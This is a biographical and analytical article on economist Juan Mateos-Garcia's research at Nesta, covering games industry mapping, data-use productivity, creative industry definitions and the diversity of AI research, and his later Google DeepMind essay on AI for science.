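# Juan Mateos-Garcia: From Nesta's Data Analytics to Google DeepMind

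## Education and creative economy research at Nesta

Juan Mateos-Garcia is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects science and the economy. He works at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and spent much of his earlier career at Nesta, a UK research and innovation foundation. Much of the debate on AI's economic effects is about how to measure who uses the technology, what they use it for, and whether it makes them more productive. Official statistics are slow to provide this information because they sort firms into industries that statisticians defined years earlier. Mateos-Garcia was working on this problem well before the current AI boom, and one of his first subjects was video games.

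### Degrees and posts

He has a degree in economics from the University of Salamanca and a master's in Science and Technology Policy from the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU), according to CCCB Lab's *Juan Mateos García*. SPRU works in innovation studies, which examines how new technologies arise and spread, and how firms, universities and policy shape them. A common idea in the field, which recurs in his own research, is that a new technology rarely benefits a firm by itself, because the firm usually has to change its skills and organisation as well.

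Before Nesta, Mateos-Garcia was a researcher at SPRU and at CENTRIM, an innovation management centre at the University of Brighton, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Juan Mateos-Garcia*. A June 2008 blog post, *Research Officer, Centre for Research in Innovation Management (CENTRIM)*, describes a project at the centre on British games developers, though it does not name him. Jonathan Sapsed managed the team, which worked with eight studios and asked which parts of game development they could make routine to free resources for the creative parts.

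His public profiles do not give the date he joined Nesta. He was the last of five authors on *The geography of creativity*, a report for Nesta by De Propris, Chapain and colleagues. In a review of its sequel, Graeme Evans dates the report to 2009 but describes the sequel as commissioned research, so Mateos-Garcia's authorship of the first report does not show that he was on Nesta's staff. He was there by February 2011, when Ian Livingstone and Alex Hope credited him in *Next Gen* as one of two Nesta researchers behind their review of skills. In April 2013, when he published *A Manifesto for the Creative Economy* with Hasan Bakhshi and Ian Hargreaves, he was Creative Industries Research Fellow at both Nesta and CENTRIM.

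The later titles are harder to date. Robohub's *Juan Mateos-Garcia* lists him as head of innovation mapping. Innovation mapping uses large datasets such as company websites, not just official statistics, to measure new technologies and industries. The profile includes a 2016 project among his past work, so he held the title in 2016 or later. He then became director of innovation mapping and finally director of data analytics, the title given on Nesta's page for him as a former staff member, *Juan Mateos-Garcia*. In that last role he led a team of data scientists, engineers, policy specialists and ethicists.

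### Games, skills and school computing

Mateos-Garcia wrote most of his early Nesta work with Hasan Bakhshi, an economist who had worked at the Bank of England, the Foreign Office and Lehman Brothers. Bakhshi joined Nesta in 2006 and led its research on the creative industries, according to Policy Review TV's *Hasan Bakhshi*. Nesta is a charity funded by an endowment from the National Lottery, and much of its research, including the two men's early briefings, aims to change government policy. In *The Innovation Game* (2010), they proposed adjusting the tax credit for research and development to suit games studios. Britain had slipped from third to perhaps sixth place in the world rankings for games development since 2008, and they thought generous tax breaks abroad explained the fall.

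That summer Ed Vaizey, the minister for the creative industries, had asked for a review of skills in games and visual effects. Livingstone, life president of the games company Eidos, and Hope, managing director of the effects company Double Negative, led the review. Bakhshi and Mateos-Garcia did the research and drafted the text. A later account by Real Ideas, a British organisation, credits them with developing the recommendations too.

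Their evidence was unusually broad for a sector review. They surveyed 564 young people, 918 parents, over 400 teachers, 224 games companies and 84 visual effects companies, and questioned about 1,850 people who worked in the two industries or wanted to. Livingstone and Hope concluded that schools taught information and communication technology (ICT) mostly as office skills, with little of the programming and computer science that the industries needed. Specialist games and effects courses at universities produced more graduates than there were jobs, but because of what the courses taught, employers complained about the talent on offer and recruited abroad.

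The first of the twenty recommendations was to put computer science into the National Curriculum. Livingstone and Hope also wanted all schools to offer a GCSE (the exam that English pupils take at about 16) in the subject, and wanted it included in the English Baccalaureate, the government's list of core subjects. In its response, *Government focus on skills development*, the government accepted that the teaching of ICT and computer science needed reform. Nesta recounts that in 2012 the education secretary, Michael Gove, announced a consultation on withdrawing the existing ICT curriculum. By the following spring, he had agreed to include computer science in the Baccalaureate.

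Nesta credits *Next Gen* with wholesale reform of school computing in England, though it is judging its own work. Livingstone and Hope consulted the Royal Society, the British Computer Society's academy and the teachers' group Computing at School while drafting their proposals. The review seems to have been an important influence on the reform, but one of several.

Livingstone and Hope's review opened with the same fall from third to sixth place and blamed the industries' troubles mainly on education, but four months earlier Bakhshi and Mateos-Garcia had attributed the fall to foreign tax breaks. A drop over two years is hard to blame on schools, which change slowly. In another briefing, *The Money Game*, Bakhshi, Mateos-Garcia and Tim Gatland wrote that better university courses would not stop the near-term decline. The urgency of the review's opening pages depended somewhat on the ranking,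 but the case for teaching children to program does not.

### The datavores

Bakhshi and Mateos-Garcia next studied whether firms that made serious use of their data did any better, at a time when "big data" was widely discussed. For *Rise of the Datavores* (2012), they designed a survey with researchers at Google, and the polling company Ipsos MORI conducted it by telephone with 500 UK firms. All had at least 50 employees and earned money or advertised online, so the sample represents the internet economy rather than British business as a whole. About 18 per cent of the firms relied mainly on data and analysis when looking for ways to raise sales, and Bakhshi and Mateos-Garcia called them datavores.

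The harder test came in *The analytical firm* (2014), by Bakhshi, Albert Bravo-Biosca and Mateos-Garcia. They matched the survey answers to the firms' accounts for 2006 to 2012 and gave each firm a data score with three parts: how comprehensively it collected data on its online customers, how many techniques it used to analyse and report them, and how much its decisions drew on the results. They then estimated a production function, an equation that predicts a firm's output from what it puts in:

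ln(Y) = β₀ + β₁ ln(K) + β₂ ln(L) + β₃ Data + controls + ε

Here Y is value added (sales minus cost of goods sold), K is the firm's tangible capital and L is its number of employees. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more a firm produces from the same capital and labour when its data score is higher. The controls include the firm's age, its average pay, its share of IT staff and how innovative it said it was.

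A firm one standard deviation above the average on the data score was about 8 per cent more productive. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly half a per cent to 19 per cent. Of the score's components, analysis and reporting went with about 11 per cent higher productivity, while data collection had no clear link with productivity after controls. Firms that analysed a lot and let employees decide how to do their work had a productivity premium of 18.6 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for equally analytical firms with centralised decisions. This fits an older finding in innovation studies that technology raises productivity where the organisation changes with it.

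These findings do not show that data use caused the higher productivity, as Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledged. They surveyed data practices only once, so they could not observe whether firms improved after adopting analytics. Well-run firms may both use data and make money. The controls are of limited help because only 300 of the 500 firms supplied figures on IT staff, and those firms were smaller than the rest.

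The same three economists had been less careful a few months before. In *Inside the Datavores* (2014), a four-page briefing for business readers, they wrote that firms making greater use of data were 8 per cent more productive "as a result". The working paper does not support that causal claim. Studies of newer tools, including AI, face the same difficulty because the first firms to adopt them are seldom typical. The British government now runs its own survey of business data use, and published the methods of its second round in DSIT's *Business data use and productivity study (wave 2)* (2025).

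### Redefining the creative industries

*A Manifesto for the Creative Economy* is the most ambitious thing Mateos-Garcia worked on in these years. Bakhshi was the lead author, and Hargreaves, a former newspaper editor, had recently led a government review of intellectual property. They started from a complaint about the statistics on the creative industries. In 1998 the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) had defined these industries as thirteen sectors that depend on individual creativity and intellectual property, but it never published a method for deciding which industries counted. In December 2011 it dropped two software-related industries and occupations from the list, which removed £25.9 billion of measured output. Nesta's *Putting Creativity on the Map* points out that a casual reader of the figures could mistake the change for an industrial collapse.

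The replacement method came from Bakhshi, Freeman and Higgs (2013), in *A Dynamic Mapping of the UK's Creative Industries*, a paper on which Mateos-Garcia was not an author. It begins with jobs. The researchers scored every occupation in the official classification on five questions:

- Does the worker solve problems in novel ways?
- Does the role resist mechanisation?
- Does the work vary from one task to the next?
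- Is the result creative whatever the setting?
- Does the worker interpret material instead of just transforming it?

Occupations that scored well on most of these criteria counted as creative. The researchers then calculated each industry's creative intensity (the share of its workforce in creative occupations) and classified those with markedly high shares as creative industries. The creative economy also includes people with creative jobs in other industries, such as a designer at a bank.

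On this count the creative industries employed about 1.36 million people in 2010. Another 1.14 million did creative work in other industries, which brings the creative economy to 2.5 million jobs, or 8.7 per cent of the workforce. Bakhshi and colleagues also put the creative economy at 9.7 per cent of the UK's gross value added. The creative industries alone accounted for 5.3 per cent. For the rest, they multiplied the output of every other industry by its creative intensity, which assumes that a designer at a bank produces as much as the average bank employee. They called the result indicative in the chapter that derives it, but gave it as "at least 9.7 per cent" in the introduction.

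Adopting the new definitions was the first of ten proposals. The authors also asked the government to open tax relief for research and development to more creative businesses and to loosen copyright rules. They wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to have powers to gather information on all internet markets, and they wanted schools to teach art, design and computer science together. They advised against new loan or grant schemes for the sector without hard evidence that such schemes work.

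These arguments rest on the claim that official industry codes miss much of what creative and digital firms do. Mateos-Garcia was then working on Brighton Fuse, a study of the city's creative and digital businesses, and the manifesto uses it to test the claim. The Fuse researchers had identified over 1,500 such firms in Brighton and looked up each one's industry code. The DCMS list covered only 27.2 per cent of the firms. Restoring the two software codes raised coverage to 42.5 per cent, and adding a third computing code brought it to 56.5 per cent.

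These figures are striking, but the test is partly circular, because the researchers decided which Brighton firms were creative or digital before they checked the codes. Anyone who thinks web developers belong in the IT industry will not mind that DCMS left them out. This was the main objection to the wider definition at the time, when many people held that the creative industries were about art and aesthetics and that software did not fit. Others suspected boosterism, and a broader definition does make the sector bigger. A survey of 60 firms in the two excluded codes only partly settles the matter. It found games studios and digital design agencies, but only 40 per cent of the firms saw themselves as part of Brighton's artistic and creative community.

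The manifesto gives a better reply than Brighton does. The researchers tested whether programming counted as a creative industry only because they had scored programmers as creative. They removed software workers from the list of creative occupations and repeated the analysis. Computer programming still had a relatively high creative intensity, because the industry employs many other creative people. But the grouping as a whole stopped making sense, with the manufacture of consumer electronics now looking relatively creative. The test shows that software firms and creative workers are linked in the labour market, which is arguably what matters for economic statistics, though it does not prove that writing code is a creative act.

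The scoring is more open to criticism. The authors admitted that each of the five questions is problematic on its own, and the one about mechanisation has aged worst. In 2013 they argued that machines could hardly take over the whole creative process. Generative AI now drafts text, images and code, so a statistician repeating the exercise would have to debate how to score occupations that once seemed safe from mechanisation.

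The creative intensity method got further with DCMS than *Staying Ahead*, an earlier report that Bakhshi co-wrote in 2007. Philip Schlesinger recalled in a commentary for CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, that the department had sidelined that report as too radical. In 2013 DCMS was consulting on whether to use creative intensity in its annual estimates, as Bakhshi reported in *How to bolster the status of the creative industries*, for Arts Management Network. But even the broadest set of codes had missed over four in ten of the Brighton firms, and changing the categories would not find companies that had registered under the wrong one. Mateos-Garcia later led a count of British games companies using web data, and Nesta put the total at over 1,900.

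## Mapping innovation and AI research at Nesta

The Brighton study had shown that official industry codes miss many of the companies researchers want to count. Nesta used innovation mapping to address this problem, for example in the count of games companies. Mateos-Garcia and his colleagues later applied similar methods to research papers to study how AI was spreading, who was doing the research, and whether the field was settling too early on one approach.

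### Counting games companies

In January 2014 DCMS published figures suggesting that the output of the British games industry had fallen by over 40 per cent in a year. The department had relied on the two industry codes for games, which had existed only since 2007. Companies choose their own code when they register. In a talk at the British Film Institute, *Mapping the UK Games Industry* (2014), Mateos-Garcia pointed out that they have no incentive to choose the right one, and that some, such as makers of educational games, belong to two sectors.

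For *A Map of the UK Games Industry* (2014), Mateos-Garcia, Bakhshi and Mark Lenel identified companies by the games they had released. They worked with Ukie, the industry's trade body, and went through four steps:

1. They collected the names of games and their makers from product directories and fan websites such as MobyGames. This gave them 226,302 titles and 69,343 company names. They added 3,805 companies that had a games code at Companies House, the official register, but did not appear on these sites. The total was 73,148 names.
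2. They looked for each name in company registers, allowing for small differences in spelling, and kept 8,880 confident British matches.
3. Unrelated companies can have similar names, so they searched the web for evidence that the registered company really made games. They checked 2,110 companies and found 1,679 correct matches. They then used these results to train a model that picked out probable games companies among those with little online presence, which left 2,225.
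4. They removed inactive companies in a final round of checks, and 1,902 remained.

The official business register listed 1,320 games companies in 2013. Only 35 per cent of the companies on Nesta's list had a games code, and 19 per cent had no code. Rockstar North, the developer of *Grand Theft Auto*, was registered under a different code. Studios making games for Apple's mobile devices were half as likely to have a games code as console studios.

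The two counts overlap less than their totals suggest. The 35 per cent amounts to 666 companies, about half of the official 1,320. The other half either did not make Nesta's list or had a different code at Companies House, and Mateos-Garcia and colleagues did not reconcile the two counts. The larger number is therefore an alternative estimate, not just the official count with missing companies added.

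They called their method experimental and acknowledged the errors it could make. It can miss companies that games directories do not credit, such as those that translate games or make software tools. It can also count a business that has done very little work on games, or confuse two companies with similar names.

A count of companies is also a poor measure of an industry's size, since about 95 per cent of those on the list were micro or small businesses. The researchers estimated the industry's output at up to £1.72 billion by assuming that companies outside the games codes produced as much, on average, as those inside them. Many of the companies outside were tiny, but they also included Rockstar North, with 318 employees, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

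Web data's clearest advantage is that researchers can update it cheaply. Nesta and Ukie launched an interactive version of the map in September 2016, as Kerr (2016) reported for Game Developer. MCV's *UKIE and Nesta launch UK Games Map* put the new count at 1,949 active companies. In the launch announcement on its website, Nesta also urged games businesses to check and correct their official codes, which would improve the government's figures too.

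### The innovation mapping team

The European Union helped fund Nesta's innovation mapping team through EURITO, a three-year Horizon 2020 project to develop better indicators of research and innovation. The team also worked with the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, on a 15-month project. *Chantale Tippett*, an online profile of one of the team's researchers, mentions both projects.

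Joel Klinger and Konstantinos (Kostas) Stathoulopoulos were Mateos-Garcia's main co-authors on AI. Klinger earned a doctorate in particle physics while at the University of Manchester and CERN, then worked as a government data scientist before joining Nesta. He became its data engineering senior lead and built systems to collect and process very large datasets, according to Nesta's *Joel Klinger*. Stathoulopoulos studied economics and worked as a journalist before taking a master's in data science. Nesta's *Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos* lists him as a principal researcher. He later held a fellowship at Mozilla and then joined Util, which uses machine learning to measure the social and environmental impact of listed companies.

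### The spread of deep learning

In their first joint paper on AI, *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos asked whether deep learning was a general purpose technology. Deep learning trains layered networks of artificial neurons to find patterns in large datasets. Economists call a technology general purpose if it keeps improving and many industries can use it, as with the steam engine and electricity. The benefits often take decades to arrive. American factories, for example, gained little from electric power until they rearranged their floors around small electric motors.

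They took about 134,000 papers, mostly in computer science, from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before journal review. They then used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Two of its 28 topics contained terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning", and about 15,000 papers matched one of them closely enough to count. The researchers used other databases to find where the authors worked.

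They tested whether deep learning was growing fast, spreading into new fields and having an impact in those fields, and found that it was doing all three. Its share of the papers rose from 3 per cent before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards, with increases in virtually every computing subject. In most subjects, deep learning papers were also more likely than others to be among the most cited.

These are good tests of whether deep learning was changing computer science. But the fields were all branches of computing. A general purpose technology is supposed to change the wider economy, and counts of papers and citations cannot show whether deep learning did.

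To compare countries, Klinger and colleagues divided deep learning's share of each country's computing papers by its share worldwide. A country would score 2 if 20 per cent of its papers were about deep learning, compared with 10 per cent worldwide. China was the most specialised of the large countries, as it had been before 2012. Most of the European countries they compared became relatively less specialised, though Britain and France did not. After an initial shake-up, research became more concentrated in the leading places, and they suggested that the opportunity for newcomers might be closing.

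They also compared 451 regions and found that those with both related research and related industry before 2012 tended to specialise more in deep learning later. Once they allowed for this combination, related research alone had no clear link with later specialisation. But their fullest model explained only about 16 per cent of the variation between regions, and they could not rule out other local causes such as skills or finance.

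### Measuring the diversity of AI research

One of the open questions at the end of the 2018 paper was whether some of the alternatives researchers had set aside were worth keeping, to avoid locking AI into a poor design. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos examined this question in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), which they revised in 2022. They looked at 1.84 million arXiv papers posted up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI, including applications in other sciences. They used a topic model to sort the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, then dropped 193 that were too generic or hard to interpret.

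They then measured thematic diversity, which depends on how many topics a body of research covers, how evenly it is spread over them, and how different they are. Topics count as close if they often appear in the same papers. No single number captures all of this, so the researchers used three. Balance measures how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Weitzman measure looks only at how different the topics are. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two:

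D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum counts each pair of topics once.

This example uses three invented fields of ten papers each and assumes that image recognition is 0.2 away from video recognition and 0.9 away from symbolic logic. Balance is calculated here as one minus the sum of the squared shares. Higher numbers mean more diversity in every column.

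| Invented field | Balance | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 papers on images, 5 on logic | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 5 papers on images, 5 on video | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 9 papers on images, 1 on logic | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The first field is the most diverse on the combined measure. The second is just as balanced, but its topics are nearly the same as each other. In the third, a single paper on logic keeps the Weitzman score as high as in the first.

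In the real data, balance and the Rao-Stirling measure rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly, and mostly levelled off too. The researchers repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI papers, a different topic model, and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, though some versions showed a decline.

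Klinger and colleagues called this broadly consistent with a narrowing, but it is mainly evidence that diversity plateaued at a higher level than before the deep learning boom. They acknowledged that relative measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. If AI research doubles and its topics keep the same shares, measured diversity does not change, even though the number of papers on every minority topic doubles.

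They worried that AI would depend on one technical design, but most of the topics they measured are subjects and applications. If researchers used deep learning for everything from translation to medical scans, thematic diversity could rise while the variety of methods fell. Changes in particular topics are more relevant to this worry. Topics linked to symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and logic, lost ground to computer vision and language, where deep learning had done best.

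### Companies and universities

Companies accounted for about 10 per cent of participation in AI papers, roughly ten times their share in other fields on arXiv. Klinger and colleagues compared repeated samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. They focused more on online advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, while universities did relatively more work on health, law and ethics.

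The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The researchers compared 188 of them over three years and produced eighteen estimates of the effect of being a company. Most were negative, but only five were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Several elite American universities, including Stanford and MIT, also seemed to be among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft. The difference may have been as much between leading institutions and everyone else as between business and academia. About 60 per cent of company papers had a university co-author.

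Company papers were also cited more, averaging 26 citations against 14 for the rest. They still received about twice as many after the researchers controlled for topic, year and the size of the collaboration. A minority of papers might steer a whole field this way, although citations alone do not show that anyone changed their research agenda.

Companies could also shape the field by hiring. Roman Jurowetzki and Daniel Hain, of Aalborg University Business School in Denmark, studied this with Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). The paper opened with Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. They argued that the case showed the danger of relying on companies to study the problems of their own products.

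Mateos-Garcia and his co-authors collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and used the listed affiliations to trace the careers of 60,701 researchers. About 8 per cent had moved from academia to industry. The best universities lost the most people. A quarter of the researchers who left the top five institutions in a research ranking went to industry. The most common destination was Google, whose AI laboratory Mateos-Garcia later joined.

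Highly cited researchers were more likely to leave, as were those in deep learning. The authors say deep learning researchers had a "much higher likelihood" of moving, but how much higher depends on the model. With basic controls, they were about 76 per cent more likely to move at any given time. After the authors allowed for citations, output and collaborations, the difference was about 19 per cent.

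Jurowetzki and colleagues then matched each researcher who left with a similar one who stayed. Those who left rose about 8 percentage points in the citation rankings relative to their matches, then lost about 0.7 points a year. At that rate the advantage would last about ten years. They took this as a sign that AI knowledge was being privatised, compared with a world in which these researchers had stayed in universities. That reading is hard to square with the estimates, in which the movers' published work had more influence during those years than it would have had otherwise. The Gebru affair gives a better reason to worry about the brain drain, because it concerned the research that companies discourage.

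Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia had already studied another kind of diversity in Nesta's *Gender Diversity in AI Research* (2019). They identified 74,407 AI papers on arXiv and inferred the authors' gender from their names. Women made up 13.8 per cent of AI authors, compared with 15.5 per cent in other fields. Their share had stagnated in AI while rising elsewhere. Among Google's AI authors, 11.3 per cent were women.

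In Times Higher Education's *Gender equality in AI research going backwards, study finds*, Mateos-Garcia said he was surprised that things had become worse in some ways. The report was more cautious about the long-run comparison because its figures for the 1990s came from small samples. The software that inferred gender also handled Chinese names poorly, so the comparison between countries left out China, one of the largest producers of AI research.

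### Did AI settle too early?

The history of deep learning is the best argument for public funding of neglected approaches. Many of its main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they achieved little until large datasets and powerful graphics chips, originally developed for video games, became available. If everyone had dropped neural networks in the meantime, there would have been much less to build on. Klinger and colleagues argued that today's neglected methods might prove equally valuable, either replacing deep learning or combined with it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with an older technique for searching through possible moves.

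Markets may not keep such options open. Once a design leads, investors fund the equipment and skills it needs, and rival designs look worse partly because nobody has invested in them. Early military demand, for example, led the nuclear power industry to adopt a type of reactor less suited to civilian use. A company that kept developing an alternative would bear the whole cost, but its competitors would share the benefit if it succeeded. This is a standard reason for governments to pay for research.

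The opposing view is that researchers converged on deep learning because it worked. Klinger and colleagues conceded that some diversity may be dysfunctional, because academics may stick to older methods out of habit or lack the skills and computers to change. They also supported this view in their 2018 paper, where they argued that computer scientists, who are probably less easily swayed by hype than politicians or investors, were using deep learning in ways their colleagues found useful.

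Progress since then has strengthened the case for convergence. By late 2026, systems built on deep learning had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Deep learning was clearly not a dead end, and anyone who expected its weaknesses to stop its advance within a few years was wrong.

But this does not show that the field struck the right balance. Nobody knows what other approaches would have achieved with similar investment, or whether they would have produced systems that are easier to understand and control. Older methods have also remained useful. For example, mathematicians often verify AI-written proofs with formal proof checkers, which grew out of symbolic logic.

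The concern about industry's hold on AI research has proved more lasting than the concern that the field was narrowing. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a few companies and elite institutions, mostly in rich countries, have most of the access to the best models and the computing power behind them. One exception it gives is Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds tools for African languages. This concentration of access is a problem even if deep learning was the right choice, because outsiders need access to the models to check companies' claims about them.

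One option Klinger and colleagues listed, giving university researchers their own computing power, would help with this whichever methods the researchers use. Funding neglected approaches is harder. Governments want quick economic results, so they tend to back the leading technology as well. Their research budgets are much smaller than those of the big technology companies. They also have to rely on researchers to tell them which unfashionable ideas are promising, and researchers have a reason to oversell their own. Klinger and colleagues were concerned about narrowing, but they did not think the evidence was strong enough to recommend specific measures with confidence.

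## The move to Google DeepMind and the case for AI in science

Neither Nesta nor Mateos-Garcia's public profiles give the date of his move to Google DeepMind. On X, he described his work as "social impact measurement" at DeepMind and listed Nesta among his earlier employers. A copy of that profile shows a post from April 2023, which suggests that he had moved by then, but the description itself is undated. By early 2025 he was calling himself an "impact data analyst" on Bluesky. Papers from 2026 give his affiliation as Google DeepMind but no job title.

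Both descriptions resemble his work at Nesta, except that his employer now makes the technology he measures.

### A new golden age of discovery

The fullest account of Mateos-Garcia's views on AI for science is *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), an essay he wrote with four colleagues. He was the third author, after Conor Griffin and Don Wallace, and the others were Hanna Schieve and Pushmeet Kohli. They argued that governments and research funders should speed up the use of AI in science. They interviewed over two dozen experts, including people from Google DeepMind's own projects, and acknowledged that they were writing from the perspective of a private laboratory. When Mateos-Garcia announced the essay on Bluesky, he wrote that AI for science could have more impact than chatbots.

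Griffin and colleagues note that the scientific workforce in the United States has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, but productivity growth has slowed in much of the world. They partly blame the "burden of knowledge", which means that scientists have to learn more and more before they can discover anything new. Experiments have also become more complex. Griffin and colleagues think deep learning suits problems of this scale and complexity particularly well.

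The link between science and the economy is the weakest step in this argument. Productivity also depends on investment and on how quickly firms adopt new methods. In January 2025 Mateos-Garcia reposted a question on Bluesky from someone who had not found good evidence on how much scientific discovery raises productivity growth, or how soon.

The case for using AI on particular scientific problems is much stronger. Griffin and colleagues named five opportunities, and their main examples come from Google DeepMind's own work:

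| Opportunity | Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Scientists cannot read everything relevant | Researchers used Gemini, Google's large language model (LLM), to search 200,000 papers and extract data from the relevant ones within a day |
| Data | Much of nature and society lacks usable data | Researchers predicted what proteins do and added the results to public databases |
| Experiments | Many experiments are slow and expensive | AlphaMissense classified 89 per cent of 71 million possible single-letter genetic changes as likely harmful or benign, which helps laboratories choose what to test |
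| Models | Equations miss much of the complexity of weather or economies | A deep learning system forecast the weather up to ten days ahead, faster and more accurately than traditional models |
| Solutions | There are too many candidates to try | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

Their best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Determining one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. AlphaFold's database offers 200 million predicted structures for free, and more than two million people have used it. A predicted structure is not the same as a measured one, and the number of users doesn't show how many discoveries the database has led to, but it is hard to imagine laboratories producing anything like it by hand.

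AlphaFold is a specialised AI model that does one kind of scientific task. Most scientists who use AI use it for more ordinary work. Griffin and colleagues reported that one in three postdoctoral researchers used LLMs for literature reviews, coding and editing, while far fewer scientists had built their research around AI. The evidence for breakthroughs therefore came mostly from specialised models, and the evidence for wide adoption mostly from LLMs. Tim Requarth makes a similar point in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*. He accepts that systems designed for specific problems have advanced protein biology and nuclear fusion, but thinks general adoption may just produce more of the same research faster, or more mediocre papers.

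### What a project needs

Griffin and colleagues also described what they called a production function for AI for science, with nine ingredients: problem selection, evaluation, computing power, data, organisational design, interdisciplinary work, adoption, partnerships, and safety and responsibility. It is a checklist drawn from interviews, unlike the equation in Mateos-Garcia's 2014 paper on data use.

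AlphaFold had most of the items on that list. The problem was important and had a clear measure of success. Journals required researchers to deposit protein structures in a shared database before publication, so there was plenty of good training data. Since 1994, the CASP competition had also tested predictions against real, unreleased structures. A small team concentrated on solving the problem instead of writing papers.

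Evaluation is harder when a good score does not mean a useful prediction. In weather forecasting, a model can score well by predicting rain vaguely over a large area, because a precise forecast of a storm in slightly the wrong place scores poorly on the usual metrics. Google DeepMind's forecasters therefore used more than 1,300 metrics and tested performance on practical tasks, such as predicting the track of a cyclone.

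The advice is sensible, but it comes largely from projects that succeeded. Many unsuccessful projects may also have had good data and talented teams, so without comparing successes with failures, nobody can tell which of the nine ingredients mattered most.

### Risks and policy proposals

The essay covers risks to creativity, reliability, understanding, equity and the environment. Griffin and colleagues believed that AI would eventually benefit science in all five areas, though they were less confident about equity and creativity.

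The worry about understanding is that AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without explaining why it folds that way. They replied that predictions can lead to understanding indirectly. One group searched AlphaFold's structures and found an ancient member of a family of proteins useful for editing RNA, which challenged earlier ideas about how the family evolved. This is a good reply, although it shows AI helping scientists understand something other than protein folding.

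They were less persuasive on the environment. An internal analysis suggested that determining fewer than ten protein structures by experiment uses about as much energy as training AlphaFold 2, but AlphaFold is much smaller than the LLMs that most scientists use. The essay's estimate that large data centres produced 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of global emissions dates from 2021, before the LLM boom, and the authors conceded that emissions might rise a lot. They mainly hoped that AI would help cut emissions elsewhere, for instance through better batteries, which is plausible but speculative.

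Deliberate misuse is not one of the five risks. Griffin and colleagues discussed it briefly under safety, where they doubted that anyone could list all dangerous biological knowledge in advance. They preferred to test how much a model adds to people's ability to do harm. They noted that the same abilities, such as helping to design an experiment, can be useful or dangerous depending on who has access.

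They made four policy proposals:

- Governments, laboratories and funders should ask scientists to name the most important problems suited to AI, as David Hilbert did for mathematics in 1900, and create a global fund to work on them.
- A network of "data observatories" should find gaps in scientific data and help to fill them. Decades of data from publicly funded fusion experiments, for example, remain unavailable.
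- Every postgraduate science student should have access to an introductory course on using AI.
- Governments should study how scientists use AI and experiment with new kinds of research institution.

The last proposal is closest to Mateos-Garcia's own research. The essay does not attribute its parts to individual authors, but in February 2025 he recommended a new fellowship on AI and science partly because it fitted this proposal. All four proposals would also help a company that makes AI for scientists, which is a reason to want evidence from outside the company. That does not make them bad ideas, and public datasets would benefit Google's competitors too.

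### The Toner-Rodgers study

For a few months, one study seemed to supply the missing evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with over 1,000 researchers. He reported that teams with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's most prominent economists, praised the work in the Wall Street Journal, according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*.

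The following May, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data or research and had asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor, who had reported their own concerns to the university, advised people not to rely on the findings. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its review, so it has not explained exactly what was wrong.

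Griffin and colleagues had linked to the study three times in the PDF of *A new golden age of discovery*. Two of the links supported passing mentions of new materials, and the third supported the claim that experienced materials scientists had been essential to judging an AI model's suggestions. They did not use the study's productivity figures, and none of their five opportunities depended on it.

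They removed the reference from the web version in May 2025 and added a note regretting that they had missed the warning signs. They cut the sentence about materials scientists but left the next one, which still begins with "Similarly", and a copy of the PDF saved in June 2025 still had all three links. The argument does not depend on the study, but it relies heavily on the successes of individual systems and offers little evidence of what AI does for ordinary research.

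### Does AI narrow science?

Published papers offer better evidence, and it is mixed. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Their December 2024 preprint had used 67.9 million papers, and Nature published the final version in January 2026.

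They trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. When they compared its answers with those of human experts, its F1-score, a measure of accuracy lowered by both false matches and missed ones, was 0.875 out of 1. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, 0.75 per cent of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a research project, compared with 8.70 years for the others. Early adopters may be unusual, as with the datavores, but the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They still acknowledged that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

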